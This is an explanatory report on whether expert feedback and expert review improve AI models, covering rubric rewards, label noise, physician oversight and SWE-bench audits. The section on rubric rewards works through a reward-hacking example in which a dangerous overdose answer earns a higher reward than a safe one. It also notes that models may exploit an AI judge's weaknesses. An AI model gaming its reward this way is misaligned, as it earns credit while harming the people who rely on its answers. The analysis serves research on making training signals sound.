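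Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with counselling experts in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*. Fifteen experts rated simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. Instead of training the experts to score alike, the researchers collected 8 to 10 sets of ratings for each session and averaged them. This meant they could rate fewer sessions. The 162 sets of ratings covered only 18 sessions, but could have covered 81 with two raters each.

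In adjudication, experts first judge each case independently. If they disagree, they discuss the case until they agree, or another expert decides. This limits the extra effort to disputed cases. In HealthBench, asking one more physician about each of the roughly 6,600 disputed cases would have added only about 11% to the number of judgements. But if two physicians make the same mistake, their agreement means nobody reviews the case. And if a case is so close that physicians waver, the extra verdict is little better than chance.

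Jafari and colleagues oppose adjudication for judgements like those in their study. They argue that it would force an expert to abandon a defensible position, and that long discussion may produce conformity instead of better judgement. Conformity is a real danger, since the most senior or confident person may win the argument. But the study's only joint session was the practice before the rating, and it didn't test adjudication afterwards.

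Discussion can also reveal that experts are answering different questions. A and C could have learned within minutes that one of them required an explicit reminder and the other didn't. The developer could then have replaced the boundaries factor with two criteria, whether the reply says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help when needed. Both psychiatrists would probably agree on those facts in most replies. They could still disagree about how much a missing reminder should count, but the developer would know what the dispute was about. Adjudicators should therefore record the reason for each decision and the verdict, and use those reasons to revise the instructions.

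Adding context to a prompt means stating the facts that experts would otherwise have to imagine. For example, a message about drinking more after work could come from a teenager living at home or a man already in treatment. An expert could judge the reply to each, but this takes two judgments instead of one, and neither shows how a chatbot should respond when it doesn't know which of them is writing. The developer should therefore also keep some incomplete prompts and ask experts to judge whether the reply asks for the missing facts or remains safe without them.

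Judging smaller parts of an answer can raise experts' agreement about facts but lower it on other questions. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians judged 300 answers to real patients' questions, some as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with three physicians for each answer. Judging single sentences raised chance-corrected agreement on correctness from 0.74 to 0.90, but lowered it on relevance from 0.71 to 0.32. Whether a sentence is relevant often depends on the sentences around it. Judging by sentence also took nearly twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer instead of 239.

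The change of method also changed the scores. Physicians wrote a third of the answers, and theirs were shorter than the AI models' answers. The physicians' answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when they judged one sentence at a time. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers mistook length for correctness. Those raters may also have marked down short answers for omissions, which can't be seen by checking individual sentences. Agreement was low with both methods on whether an answer communicated the risks, which depends heavily on what the answer leaves out.

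Checking only three sentences per answer cut the time to about that of judging the whole answer, and the ratings closely tracked those based on six sentences. This works for comparing the average quality of models, but a random check of three sentences will miss a single dangerous sentence in a six-sentence answer half of the time.

Keeping all verdicts preserves the most information, but two verdicts per case are too few to show how experts are divided. If 90% of physicians would accept an answer, two of them will disagree 18% of the time. If physicians are evenly split, two of them will agree half the time, and the case will then look settled. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they start, so a developer can see which approach each score reflects. They also propose sending the most disputed kinds of reply to a person for review, or making the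 model more cautious in those cases. For a message about suicide, extra caution could mean a quicker referral to a crisis line, but it could also produce the cold reply that psychiatrist B feared would end the conversation.

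## Whether training on expert feedback gives a better model

Developers hire experts to give accurate feedback so that the model trained on it does better work. The case for hiring them depends on three claims: experts' feedback is more accurate than other people's, training on more accurate feedback gives a model that scores better, and a model that scores better is more useful in practice. Most of the evidence comes from studies that tested one of these claims at a time, often without any experts.

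### What an expert can contribute

Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot whether she can deduct the cost of a new van from her taxes. An accountant can write an example answer for the chatbot to imitate, which would include the accountant's first question, how much of the driving is private. But training the chatbot to imitate the answer doesn't show it that this question matters more than the greeting.

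The accountant can instead compare two of the chatbot's replies. This is quick, but if neither reply asks about private driving, her choice can't teach the chatbot to ask. She can also correct a reply, which adds the missing question and shows where the original went wrong. The developer can then use the original and corrected replies as a preference pair.

The expert can instead write a rubric, which takes longer but lets an AI judge score any number of replies to the same question without her.

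Experts can also supply more realistic prompts. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers often asked about food, while a practitioner can write a request as it would arrive at work, with a half-completed form or a vague email from a client. She knows the standards of her profession, such as which figures an auditor expects to trace to a source, and may notice errors an outsider would miss, such as a dose that suits an adult but not a child.

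### A rubric reward with numbers

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, uses rubrics as a training signal. One of its examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of chemical quantity), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction carries risks.

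An AI judge checks each criterion in the rubric, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The table applies this rubric to two invented answers, using the weights from one of the researchers' training methods. The long answer calculates the 780 mEq, recommends giving all of it within four hours, and adds a general warning about correcting too fast. The short answer recommends 150 mEq and explains why a partial correction is safer, but shows no calculation.

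| Criterion | Weight | Long, dangerous answer | Short, safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Says that the values indicate severe acidosis and call for caution | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
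| Mentions the risks of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Reward | | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The dangerous answer gets the higher reward because it gets points for details that are worthless if the dose is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem.

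Training can also magnify the small gap between the two rewards. Gunjal and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO to generate a group of 16 answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half of the 16 answers were like the long one and half like the short one, the long ones would get +1 and the short ones −1, however small the original gap. Training would then make the long, dangerous answer more likely. A complete answer would get a higher reward than both, but the model can learn from one only if it sometimes writes one.

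A developer could prevent this by giving a reward of zero to any answer with an unsafe dose. Deciding which criteria deserve such a veto is a good use of a physician's time. Another option is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then give a low rating for an unsafe dose alone, but nobody can trace how it reached the rating. This method gave the best results overall in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues.

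The weights made little difference to average scores. A model trained with weighted criteria scored 37.2% on a medical test, and one trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%. Leaving out the criteria for common pitfalls didn't change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the language model that wrote the rubrics was bad at predicting which mistakes matter, which often takes human expertise. An average score can also hide a rare but dangerous failure like the one in the table.

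### Whether expert feedback is more accurate

Expert feedback is more accurate on some questions. Professional translators noticed differences that crowdworkers missed, but crowdworkers came closer than experts to predicting people's reports of how supported they felt. The overall gain from expert feedback therefore depends on how many prompts need expert knowledge.

Suppose that 20% of the prompts need specialist knowledge, and that on these prompts lay annotators pick the better answer 65% of the time and experts pick it 85% of the time. On the remaining prompts, both groups are right 75% of the time. Replacing every lay annotator with an expert would raise overall accuracy only from 73% to 77%. Using experts for just the specialist prompts would produce the same gain with a fifth of the expert hours.

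### How much wrong labels hurt training

Researchers can test whether a few points of accuracy matter by adding errors to a dataset on purpose. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Binary Preferences* with HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (the second answer is much better) to +3 (the first is much better). They replaced some labels with random ones, trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a harder test of the same kind.

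| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Replacing a quarter of the labels lowered the reward model's RewardBench score by 3.9 points but didn't lower its score on the other test. Afsharrad and colleagues say this result matches the clean baseline, but the model made about a quarter more errors on RewardBench. Some of that difference may be chance, because RewardBench scores also varied between 80.8% and 84.6% when the researchers instead moved labels up or down by one level. The highest score came from moving every label. A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

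Also, "25% noise" means that 25% of the labels are replaced with random ones. This reverses only about 11% of the labels, because a random label reverses a preference three times in seven.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why reward models tolerate random errors. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, which gives A a lead of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2. If a quarter of the labels become coin flips, A wins 80% of the time and its lead shrinks to 1.4, but the reward model still ranks A first.

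When many annotators make the same mistake, the wrong answer can rank first. For example, most lay annotators may prefer a confident reply that gives the wrong dose. Developers hire experts largely to catch errors like this, so experiments with random label noise probably understate what experts can add.

Errors also matter when the reward comes from a program that compares the model's answers with reference answers. Earlier researchers had reported that a model could learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one of the datasets behind this claim and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers to math problems were correct.

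After removing those answers, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on answers that were all wrong. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on mathematical tests than the same model trained on correct answers. When 10% of the answers were wrong, it scored 1.5 points lower. Five algorithms that might have made training more robust did not consistently help when half of the answers were wrong.

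The wrong answers came from the same base model, so training rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. Rewards were on average 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the right ones. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training on the wrong answers was going better.

Zhu and Kang also studied real human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with the database queries that answer them, and found errors in 372 (62%). One researcher proposed corrections, and another checked them. Five models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate on a separately corrected test than the same models trained on the originals. This is good evidence that careful correction can improve a model, but it doesn't show whether expertise matters, because the experiment didn't vary who wrote the queries. Few datasets have this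 many errors, so most developers should expect a smaller gain.

The evidence that answer keys are more sensitive to errors than preference labels is weaker than it first appears. One experiment measured how well a reward model ranks answers, and the other measured how well a trained model solves problems. Their results can be compared by the share of the benefit of correct labels that errors remove. Wrong answers to 10% of the mathematical problems removed 1.5 of the 9.8 points that separated all-correct from all-wrong training, or about 15%. Reversing about 11% of the preferences removed 3.9 of 31.1 points on RewardBench, or about 13%, and none on RM-Bench.

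Still, errors in answer keys may do more harm than errors in comparisons. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so an isolated mistake has little influence. A program that checks answers applies each reference answer literally, so a wrong one penalises every correct answer to that question. The same can happen with rubrics that name a specific fact. If the bicarbonate rubric gave the wrong dose, the judge would apply it to every answer. A developer with little money for experts might therefore do better to have them check rubrics and reference answers than make more comparisons.

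### Using a few good labels to correct many

Developers can also collect a small number of careful labels and use them to estimate the errors in the rest. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use datasets in which each answer has a label of good or bad. Their method estimates how likely each answer's label is to be wrong by matching noisy examples with clean ones that have similar content. The correction rests on the formula

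true share of good answers = (observed share − false positives) / (1 − false negatives − false positives)

Suppose annotators call 60% of a group of similar answers good. If they wrongly reject 10% of good answers and wrongly accept 30% of bad ones, the true share of good answers is (0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.3), or 50%. *CleanRM* estimates these error rates separately for each answer, because some answers are harder to judge than others, and adjusts the training penalties accordingly.

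With clean labels for 5% of the data, *CleanRM*'s reward model explained 80% of the variation in the true labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 65% without any correction. The best competing method that used no clean labels explained 77%, so most of the improvement didn't require them. The clean labels helped more on HelpSteer, where *CleanRM* explained 34% and that competing method 29%. Qwen3-8B also scored higher on the HarmBench safety test after training against the corrected reward model (0.794) than after training against the uncorrected one (0.665).

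These results show that the method works when the clean labels are correct. Pan and colleagues treated the datasets' original labels as the truth and added simulated errors to them, so no experts were involved. If a developer used expert labels instead, those labels would reflect the experts' disagreements. If a quarter of the "clean" labels depended on which physician made them, the method would treat that physician's preferences as correct.

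Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, manage without clean labels and use only the annotators' identities. They assume that an annotator with reliability β sometimes follows the correct pattern and otherwise guesses:

probability of her label = β × the model's probability for it + (1 − β) / number of possible labels

Suppose a comment can be toxic, neutral or healthy, and the model gives "healthy" a probability of 5%. If an annotator with a β of 0.9 picks "healthy", the formula gives her choice a probability of only 8%, so her label strongly influences the model. If her β were 0.1, the probability would be 31%, close to the one-in-three chance of a random guess, and her label would have little influence. The method learns each annotator's β and the model's own predictions together.

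On three datasets labelled by real crowdworkers, *REALM* beat the best competing method by an average of 2.9 points. The researchers trained only small models on tasks with fixed categories, and they chose the most and least reliable annotators, which probably made the gains larger. The method can recognise one expert among many careless annotators, because careless errors don't form a pattern. But, as with Huang and colleagues' method, an expert who disagrees with a mistaken majority will look unreliable.

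### HelpSteer3's specialist annotators

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether training on experts' labels makes a better model. The researchers collected Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset in four parts. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science and mathematics (STEM) part, experience as software engineers for the coding part, and fluency in the language for the multilingual part. The general part had lower requirements. The researchers then trained reward models on different parts of the data and evaluated them on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

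| Training data | RM-Bench, mathematics | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, mathematics | JudgeBench, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 79.8% | 63.1% | 82.1% | 59.5% |
| STEM | 79.9% | 68.5% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Code | 71.4% | 65.5% | 83.9% | 54.8% |

Specialists' labels gave the model no clear advantage in the specialists' own field. The software engineers' labels did worse than the STEM labels on both coding tests, and worse than the general labels on one. In mathematics, the STEM labels did no better than the general ones. Some of these differences may be noise. The JudgeBench coding scores are consistent with a test of only 42 pairs, and if so, the code and general models differ by two answers.

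Wang and colleagues suspect that the engineers judged the code by different standards from those the tests measure. The engineers were instructed to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, because other people have to read and maintain real software. The tests measure only whether the code works. A reward model could therefore have learned professional standards and scored lower as a result, but neither test can show whether this happened.

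The parts of the dataset differed in more than the annotators' qualifications. The coding prompts came from an older collection of conversations than the general and STEM prompts. The general part had 18,638 examples, the coding part 8,857 and the STEM part 4,918. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators. No group of lay annotators judged the same pairs as the specialists, so the results can't isolate the effect of expertise.

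Such differences can have large effects. A reward model trained on only the multilingual part scored highest on RM-Bench, at 82.4%, although the English parts included all the scientists and engineers. It did better mainly because answer length affected its scores less. The reward model trained on the English parts scored a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual model's rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

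The multilingual reward model's accuracy did not carry over to the language model trained with it. Wang and colleagues used three reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger language model, and tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers.

| Reward model used in training | RM-Bench accuracy | Arena-Hard score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | | 62.4 |
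| An earlier Nvidia reward model | 70.7% | 80.7 |
| English parts of HelpSteer3 | 79.9% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual part of HelpSteer3 | 82.4% | 69.8 |

The most accurate reward model produced the smallest improvement. The training prompts also differed, which may explain part of this. Or the AI judge may score long answers higher, in which case the length bias that hurt the English reward model on RM-Bench would have helped on Arena-Hard. A gain in label accuracy can disappear or become a loss from one test to the next, even before anyone uses the model for real work.

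### Rubrics by physicians and by models

Gunjal and colleagues compared expert-written and model-written rubrics for the same kind of task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Method of training | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| An AI judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
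| An AI judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's when the model could see a reference answer. The 1.1-point difference is too small to mean much, because a similar set-up with model-written rubrics scored 37.2% elsewhere in the same study. The physicians' rubrics might even have had an advantage, since physicians also wrote the rubrics used in the test.

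But this doesn't show that the experts were unnecessary. Gunjal and colleagues treat the reference answers as a form of expert guidance, and rubrics the model wrote without them scored almost 4 points lower. The model that simply imitated the expert answers had the worst result in the table. How the developer used the experts' work mattered more than whether a physician or a model wrote the rubric. Part of the gap between imitation and rubric training may come from the test, which scores answers against the kind of checklist that the rubric-trained models had practised on.

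*Compute as Teacher* (2025) has a model write rubrics without any human input. The model combines several of its own answers into a substitute for the reference answer, then writes a rubric from that. Training on these rubrics worked about as well as training on physicians' rubrics for two of the three models tested.

Defenders of expert rubrics can argue that they matter more for the most capable models than for small ones. A small model still has a lot of ordinary medical knowledge to learn, and a stronger model can put that knowledge in a rubric. In the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o and o3-mini were far ahead of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the rubrics they wrote. A developer of the most capable models has no stronger model to write the rubrics, and the remaining mistakes may be ones only a practitioner would notice. This argument is plausible, but the experiments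 don't test it.

The scores also depend on an AI judge. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded answers both during training and in the final test, so a model that learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses would have kept that advantage in the test. No patients or physicians used the resulting models.

### When experts explain their own standards

A model can learn from a rubric only what the expert managed to write down. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested how well experts' descriptions of their standards match their judgements. Nine experts, three in language technology research and six in the IT industry, had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The researchers later asked them about their background, their criteria for each quality and the reasons for their scores on some examples. They then tried to make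 Llama-3.1-8B give the same scores as each expert.

One method was model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters. For each of the nine experts, the researchers edited the model with a few of the expert's scored examples and a description of her background, then repeated this with her stated criteria added. With the criteria, the model's scores matched the expert's less often for seven experts, equally often for one and more often for one. The table shows the average rate of exact matches across all nine.

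| Method | Average match |
|---|---|
| No information about the expert | 16.1% |
| A few scored examples in the prompt | 27.1% |
| Further training on the expert's scores | 33.3% |
| Editing with background | 29.4% |
| Editing with background and criteria | 26.3% |
| Editing with background, criteria and reasons | 24.3% |

Most of the individual changes were small. A single changed score out of 43 would produce one expert's 2.3-point loss. But if the criteria made no real difference, at least seven of the eight changes would be losses only about 4% of the time.

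Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can use but not fully put into words. The experts also described their criteria after scoring, so their descriptions may be tidier than the criteria they used. The method could also be at fault, since researchers developed model editing mainly to change single facts, and a small model may have handled a long description poorly.

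The result is a reason for caution about general criteria, such as how an expert judges innovativeness. It is less relevant to rubrics for a single task, where the expert can name the dose or the missing question. Gunjal and colleagues also found in their experiments that applying the same generic checklist to every prompt worked worse than writing a rubric for each one. A developer can test an expert's rubric with little effort by asking the expert to rank several answers without it. If the rubric ranks them differently, the expert can look for what she left out.

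### A trial that could settle the question

A fair trial would randomly assign realistic prompts and answers from one set to experts and lay annotators. Both groups would get the same instructions, time and sources, because otherwise a better result might come from more care rather than more knowledge. The developer would then train the same model several times on each set of labels.

The trial should compare expert and lay feedback at equal budgets as well as equal numbers of labels. At the average rates that Mercor reports, an hour of an expert's time costs as much as 3.6 hours of an ordinary AI trainer's. If lay annotators are right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority of three will be right 84% of the time. An expert who is right 85% of the time would then add almost no accuracy for the money. If the lay annotators share their mistakes, voting won't help, and the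 expert may be worth her higher pay.

Practitioners who did none of the labelling would judge the finished models on new tasks from their own work, without knowing which model wrote each response. Detecting a win rate of 55% instead of 50% would take about 800 comparisons. If each takes an hour, as in GDPval, the judging would cost about $90,000 at Mercor's average rate. Mercor pays its experts about that much every half hour, so this is a small sum for a company that buys expert data.

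None of the comparisons above meets these conditions. HelpSteer3 gave its specialists different prompts from everyone else, and the rubric experiments compared physicians with language models rather than lay people. A developer may have run such a trial privately. Wang and colleagues point out that leading AI companies still hire specialists despite having the strongest models, and take this as a sign that the data is valuable. The companies may know something that outsiders don't, but their hiring shows only that they expect a benefit.

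## Whether expert review of finished work raises its quality

An expert can also improve a model's work without training the model. In a review, she inspects finished work and then accepts, rejects or changes it. An accountant might check the chatbot's answer about the van before the café owner sees it, or a mathematician might check a test question before a developer uses it to score models.

An expert reviewer can fix faults in finished work, but she will miss some and will also wrongly change some things that were already right. The work improves only if her fixes outweigh the errors she introduces.

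### A simple model of review

A short formula can show how repairs and damage trade off. It is an illustration with invented values, not a finding:

average gain per item = p × s × g − (1 − p) × f × h

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of items that are faulty | 30% or 4% |
| s | Share of faulty items that the reviewer detects | 0.7 |
| g | Gain from each repair | 1 |
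| f | Share of sound items that she wrongly flags | 0.1 |
| h | Harm from each needless change | 0.5 |

A hypothetical reviewer fixes 70% of faulty items, raising the quality of each by 1 point, and needlessly changes 10% of sound items, lowering each by 0.5 points. If 30% of the items are faulty, her repairs add 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.21 points per item and her needless changes subtract 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.035, for a net gain of 0.175. If only 4% are faulty, repairs add 0.028 and needless changes subtract 0.048, for a net loss of 0.02. She breaks even when about 6.7% of the items are faulty.

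Review can therefore stop raising quality as models improve, even if reviewers stay equally good. The remaining faults may also be harder to see. If the reviewer detected only 35% of them, 12.5% of the items would have to be faulty for her to break even. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed about HealthBench answers that were clearly good or clearly bad, and disagreed about borderline ones. Part of that pattern is automatic, because the researchers used the physicians' own verdicts to measure answer quality. Still, a better model produces fewer of the clearly bad answers that reviewers catch most easily.

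If each repair prevents a dangerous overdose and is worth 10 instead of 1, the original reviewer breaks even when only 0.7% of items are faulty. The harm from a false alarm also varies. Throwing out a sound test question does little harm if there are a thousand others, but rewriting a correct dose could hurt someone. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time, most of which is spent on sound items when faults are rare.

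### Physicians who edit AI drafts

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tests review fairly directly. In it, an AI system called g-AMIE held first consultations with simulated patients and drafted notes and a message to each patient. An overseeing primary care physician could then edit the message before deciding whether to accept it.

The physicians accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages. They saw no clinically significant reason to edit the message in 55% of scenarios, compared with 58.3% when other primary care physicians had written it and 45% when nurse practitioners or physician assistants had. An independent panel compared edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement from the edits, including in the diagnoses and treatment plans.

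The edits may still have helped. The percentages suggest a set of 60 scenarios, which would be too few to rule out a modest gain. The physicians also refused 6.7% of the messages. If those were the worst ones, refusing them may have protected patients more than any edit did, and a comparison of edited with unedited notes wouldn't show that benefit. The researchers add that the usual standards for medical notes, such as a preference for brevity, may not suit notes written with AI.

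*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) reports a pilot in which three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts 4.86 on average, where 5 meant equal in quality to their own usual reports. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content but did not report a significant saving in time. The researchers call this an accountability paradox because a physician who is responsible for the whole report has to check the correct parts too.

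One of the 24 cases raised a minor concern. At that rate, about 4%, the reviewer in the example did more harm than good. But with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 21%, and nobody in the pilot measured whether the edits helped.

Changes can also introduce faults. *Editing with AI* (2025) compared three ways for doctors to answer patients' questions: writing from scratch, correcting a model's draft by hand, and telling the model what to correct. Telling the model took less effort than correcting by hand, but it occasionally introduced technical errors and ambiguities. A doctor who asks for a change to one sentence therefore has to reread the rest of the answer too.

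### Overruling a system that is usually right

Researchers have spent longer studying the more general question of whether a person and an AI system do better together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

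| How people with AI compared | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With people or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 |
| The same, when people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something | +0.19 |

People usually performed better with AI than without it, but when the AI was better than they were, their involvement usually made the results worse than the AI's alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final decision, much as a reviewer does.

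One of the pooled experiments shows why the reviewer's skill matters. The AI system was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People alone correctly classified 55% of the hotel reviews and 81% of the birds. With the AI's suggestions, they reached 69% on the hotel reviews, four points below the AI alone, and 90% on the birds.

The AI's error rate, p, was 27% in both tasks, so the difference came from the people. They must have overruled at least 5% of the AI's correct answers to lose four points on the hotel reviews, and corrected at least 63% of its mistakes to gain 17 points on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

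The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because whichever of the two did better in an experiment may have been partly lucky, which inflates the score the combination has to beat. Most of the experiments also involved choosing among fixed options, while editing an AI's draft is closer to creating something. The estimated effect for creation tasks is positive, but it comes from only 34 results and can't be distinguished from zero.

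Advice on how to improve the combination is also uncertain. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it made its suggestion, made no significant difference on average. Dividing a task so that the person and the AI each do the part they are better at seems promising, but only three of the experiments tried it.

Later trials with doctors used much more capable AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Access to a language model barely improved their diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

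*From Tool to Teammate* reports better results from a more structured process. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. The 70 clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. Seeing the two opinions side by side may make good advice harder to ignore, but the trials differed in too many other ways to show that this caused the better results.

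The size of the benefit varies elsewhere too. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, the format of the advice had a large effect. A model's standard output raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either gain could have been due to chance.

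These trials mostly test whether AI improves a doctor's work. Evaluating expert review means testing whether a doctor improves the AI's work, which requires a comparison with the AI's score alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI alone scored 90%, while clinicians working with it scored 82% and 85%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the clinicians made the results worse, but it gives no sign that they improved them.

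Defenders of medical review can reply that written cases favour the AI, because someone has already noticed the relevant facts and written them down. A doctor who can examine the patient may catch an error that a reader of the case would miss. They can also say that an average score gives a fatal mistake the same weight as a harmless one. Both replies are reasonable, and a trial could test them by using real consultations and counting dangerous errors separately.

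### When reviewers reject good work

A false-alarm rate is hard to measure because it requires work already known to be sound. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found such work in open-source software. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from real projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of an issue, such as a bug, and the project's code from before the fix. The model's change counts as a solution if it passes automatic tests.

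For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (people who decide which changes enter a project's code) reviewed 296 proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) written by AI and 47 written by people, without being told which were which. The projects had adopted all 47 human-written changes years before, so ideally the maintainers would have accepted every one, but they accepted about 68%.

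Some of the other 32% were rejected for good reason. Standards may have risen since the projects adopted the changes, or the original decision to adopt them may have been a mistake. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use. With only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could be between about 55% and 81%. But the maintainers judged the human changes to be on average 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor problems.

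If the true false-alarm rate were 32% and the other values in the example stayed the same, review would improve the work only when more than 19% of the items were faulty. In software, however, a maintainer usually asks the author to revise the change, so a false alarm is more likely to waste the author's time than to make the code worse.

The maintainers also found many problems that the automatic tests had missed, since every AI change they rejected in the main analysis had passed those tests. METR estimates that they would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass, even after adjusting for how strictly they judge human work. Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The AI systems date from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt each, so the estimate doesn't show what newer systems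 could do with feedback.

METR adjusts for maintainers' strictness by dividing the acceptance rate for AI changes by the 68% rate for human ones. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. That score equals the share of good changes only if maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, only about 41% of the model's changes would be good.

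### Faults that expert screening missed

Later reviewers can recheck the problems in benchmarks, which developers use to score models, and see how many faults earlier experts missed.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an unusually careful screening, in which 93 software developers examined 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Three developers independently rated each problem on whether its description was too vague to work from and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. If any of the three reported a serious fault, OpenAI discarded the problem. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI built the 500-problem SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

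The rule catches more flawed problems but also discards many sound ones. If each developer wrongly flags 10% of sound problems and they err independently, the rule discards 27% of the sound problems. This mattered little to OpenAI, because it needed only 500 problems. The screening also seems to have helped. GPT-4o's best result rose from 16% to 33.2%, and scores rose even among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible problems and not just hard ones.

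Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on a review of 138 problems from the benchmark that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138 problems.

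In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. A model could fix the bug and still fail because it had named its function something else. In another case, the description covered one bug but the tests covered three. The original developers had been asked to look for this kind of fault.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, which a strong model had kept failing and which were therefore more likely to be broken. About 82 of them were faulty, which is at least 16% of the full 500, since the audit did not cover the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass those.

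The minimum allows a rough estimate of the share of faulty problems that the original screening caught. That share is at most about 93% if every problem it removed was faulty, and at most about 87% if only half were. Screening can therefore catch most faulty problems and still leave many behind when the original material is poor.

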